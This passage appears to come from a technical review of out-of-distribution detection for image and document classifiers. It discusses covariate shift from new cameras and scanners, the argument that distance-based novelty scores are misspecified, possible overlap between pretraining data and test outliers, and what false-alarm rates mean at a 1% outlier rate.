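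MCM's AUROC fell from 74.3% to 68.8% when the altered images were included. All nine CLIP-based detectors lost between 3.7 and 7.3 points, although their ranking stayed much the same. Noda and colleagues suggest that learning from a few labelled images ties a detector to the style of those images. The evidence for this is slight, because the detectors that learned this way lost 5.9 points on average, compared with 5.3 for the others. All nine detectors compare images with names, so these results may not apply to a Mahalanobis or kNN score on image features.

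Di Salvo and colleagues' medical results come closer to measuring the problem for image distances. Mahalanobis++ separated images from new scanners better than images of other cancers and species (92.6% against 83.8%). The researchers count a new scanner as something to detect, so both figures are successes in their study. But a hospital that wanted alerts only for unfamiliar tumours would also get alerts for many ordinary tumours imaged on the new scanner.

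There are good reasons to want a detector to flag covariate shift, and good reasons to want it to ignore it. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, treats changes of imaging equipment, image quality and patient group as shifts worth detecting. It notes that adding these images to the training data can later help a model generalise. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) separates new-class detection, which should accept every altered image of a known class, from failure detection, which should accept only those that the classifier gets right. Failure detection should therefore flag a badly blurred photo of a dog if the classifier would label it a cat. The paper found that all the detectors it tested responded to covariate shift, so a user who wants to detect only new classes has to take further steps.

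With a frozen encoder, a simple step is to add images from every camera to the reference set. A kNN detector only has to store their features. Adding these images won't help with an unexpected camera, and it may make a Mahalanobis score less sensitive to outliers that differ in the same directions as the cameras.

### Are distances the wrong question?

Li and colleagues call the use of supervised models trained on known data to detect novelty "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". A distance measures whether an image's features are unusual among the known data, but the user wants to know whether the image came from a different distribution. An image can have unusual features without being an outlier, and an outlier can have ordinary features, as with the dogs that their network mistook for cats.

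They also make a more general argument about probability. By Bayes' rule, the chance that x is an outlier depends on the ratio

p(x | outlier) / p(x | known)

A detector fitted only to known data can estimate the density of that data but has no information about the density of outliers. Suppose the known data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outliers follow one with the same variance but mean 2. Scoring each point x by its distance from the known mean gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Using x itself as the score gives 92.1%, the best possible result, because a higher x always makes an outlier more likely. But choosing x requires knowing that the outliers lie above the known mean, because if their mean is −2 instead, x gives only 7.9% while distance still gives 85.5%.

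Their experiments show the same problem in real features. With a small ViT, restricting the Mahalanobis score to the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD considerably worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist plants. In another test, they gradually replaced the estimated covariance of a ResNet-50's features with one that weights all directions equally. This made the Gaussian model fit the known data less well, but detection on ImageNet-OOD improved at every step.

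Training on some outliers has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class, "novel", using cups and skyscrapers as the novel examples. The network classed bottles and cans as novel, but not reliably hamsters and mice, which are more like the known classes.

The objection is most convincing for encoders trained only to separate the known classes, because that training, unlike pretraining, did not reward learning anything else. Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining over many classes generally improves detection, though they consider it insufficient. Barkley and colleagues reached 97.0% on the easier CIFAR pair with a frozen encoder, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole approach is misconceived.

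Some of the best results may be inflated by overlap between the pretraining data and the test outliers. Li and colleagues compared 54 models on ImageNet-OOD, whose outliers come from ImageNet-21K, and found that MSP's AUROC jumped for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K. They attribute the jump to this overlap.

Distance scores can also miss information that features contain when the inputs are documents rather than photographs. *Decodable but Not Detectable* measured how a document classifier's features changed when parts of the network were switched off. In four tests with a new document type, a Mahalanobis score on these measurements had an AUROC of 82% to 91%, far above chance, while a linear classifier trained with the outliers had 96% to 99%.

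Li and colleagues are right that no distance can be the best detector for every kind of outlier, and that a larger encoder doesn't change this. But their preferred alternative, adding a class for everything else, needs examples that resemble future outliers, and they acknowledge that this is often unrealistic. Without such examples, a user must assume something about what makes an image novel. When novelty means a new kind of object, it is reasonable to assume that novel images will be far from known ones in the features of a broadly pretrained encoder.

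### What the error rates mean in use

Suppose a detector has an FPR@95 of 35%, close to the average that Janiak and colleagues found for encoders trained on ImageNet-1K labels. It receives 10,000 images, of which 1% are outliers. Its threshold accepts 95% of known images, so it flags 495 of the 9,900. It also flags 65 of the 100 outliers and misses the other 35. Only about 12% of the 560 flagged images are outliers.

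The detector is still useful, because finding 65 outliers by random search would mean checking about 6,500 images. But a better encoder would hardly improve the share of correct alarms at this threshold. Even if the detector caught all 100 outliers, the 495 false alarms would remain and only 17% of alarms would be correct.

If 1,000 of the known images came from a new camera and the detector flagged 30% of them, false alarms would rise to 745 and the share of alarms that were correct would fall to 8%.

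A stricter threshold has much more effect. A detector that accepted 99.5% of known images would raise only about 50 false alarms, but with the same features it would also miss more outliers, perhaps many more. An encoder good enough to catch 65 outliers at that threshold would raise the share of correct alarms to about 57%.
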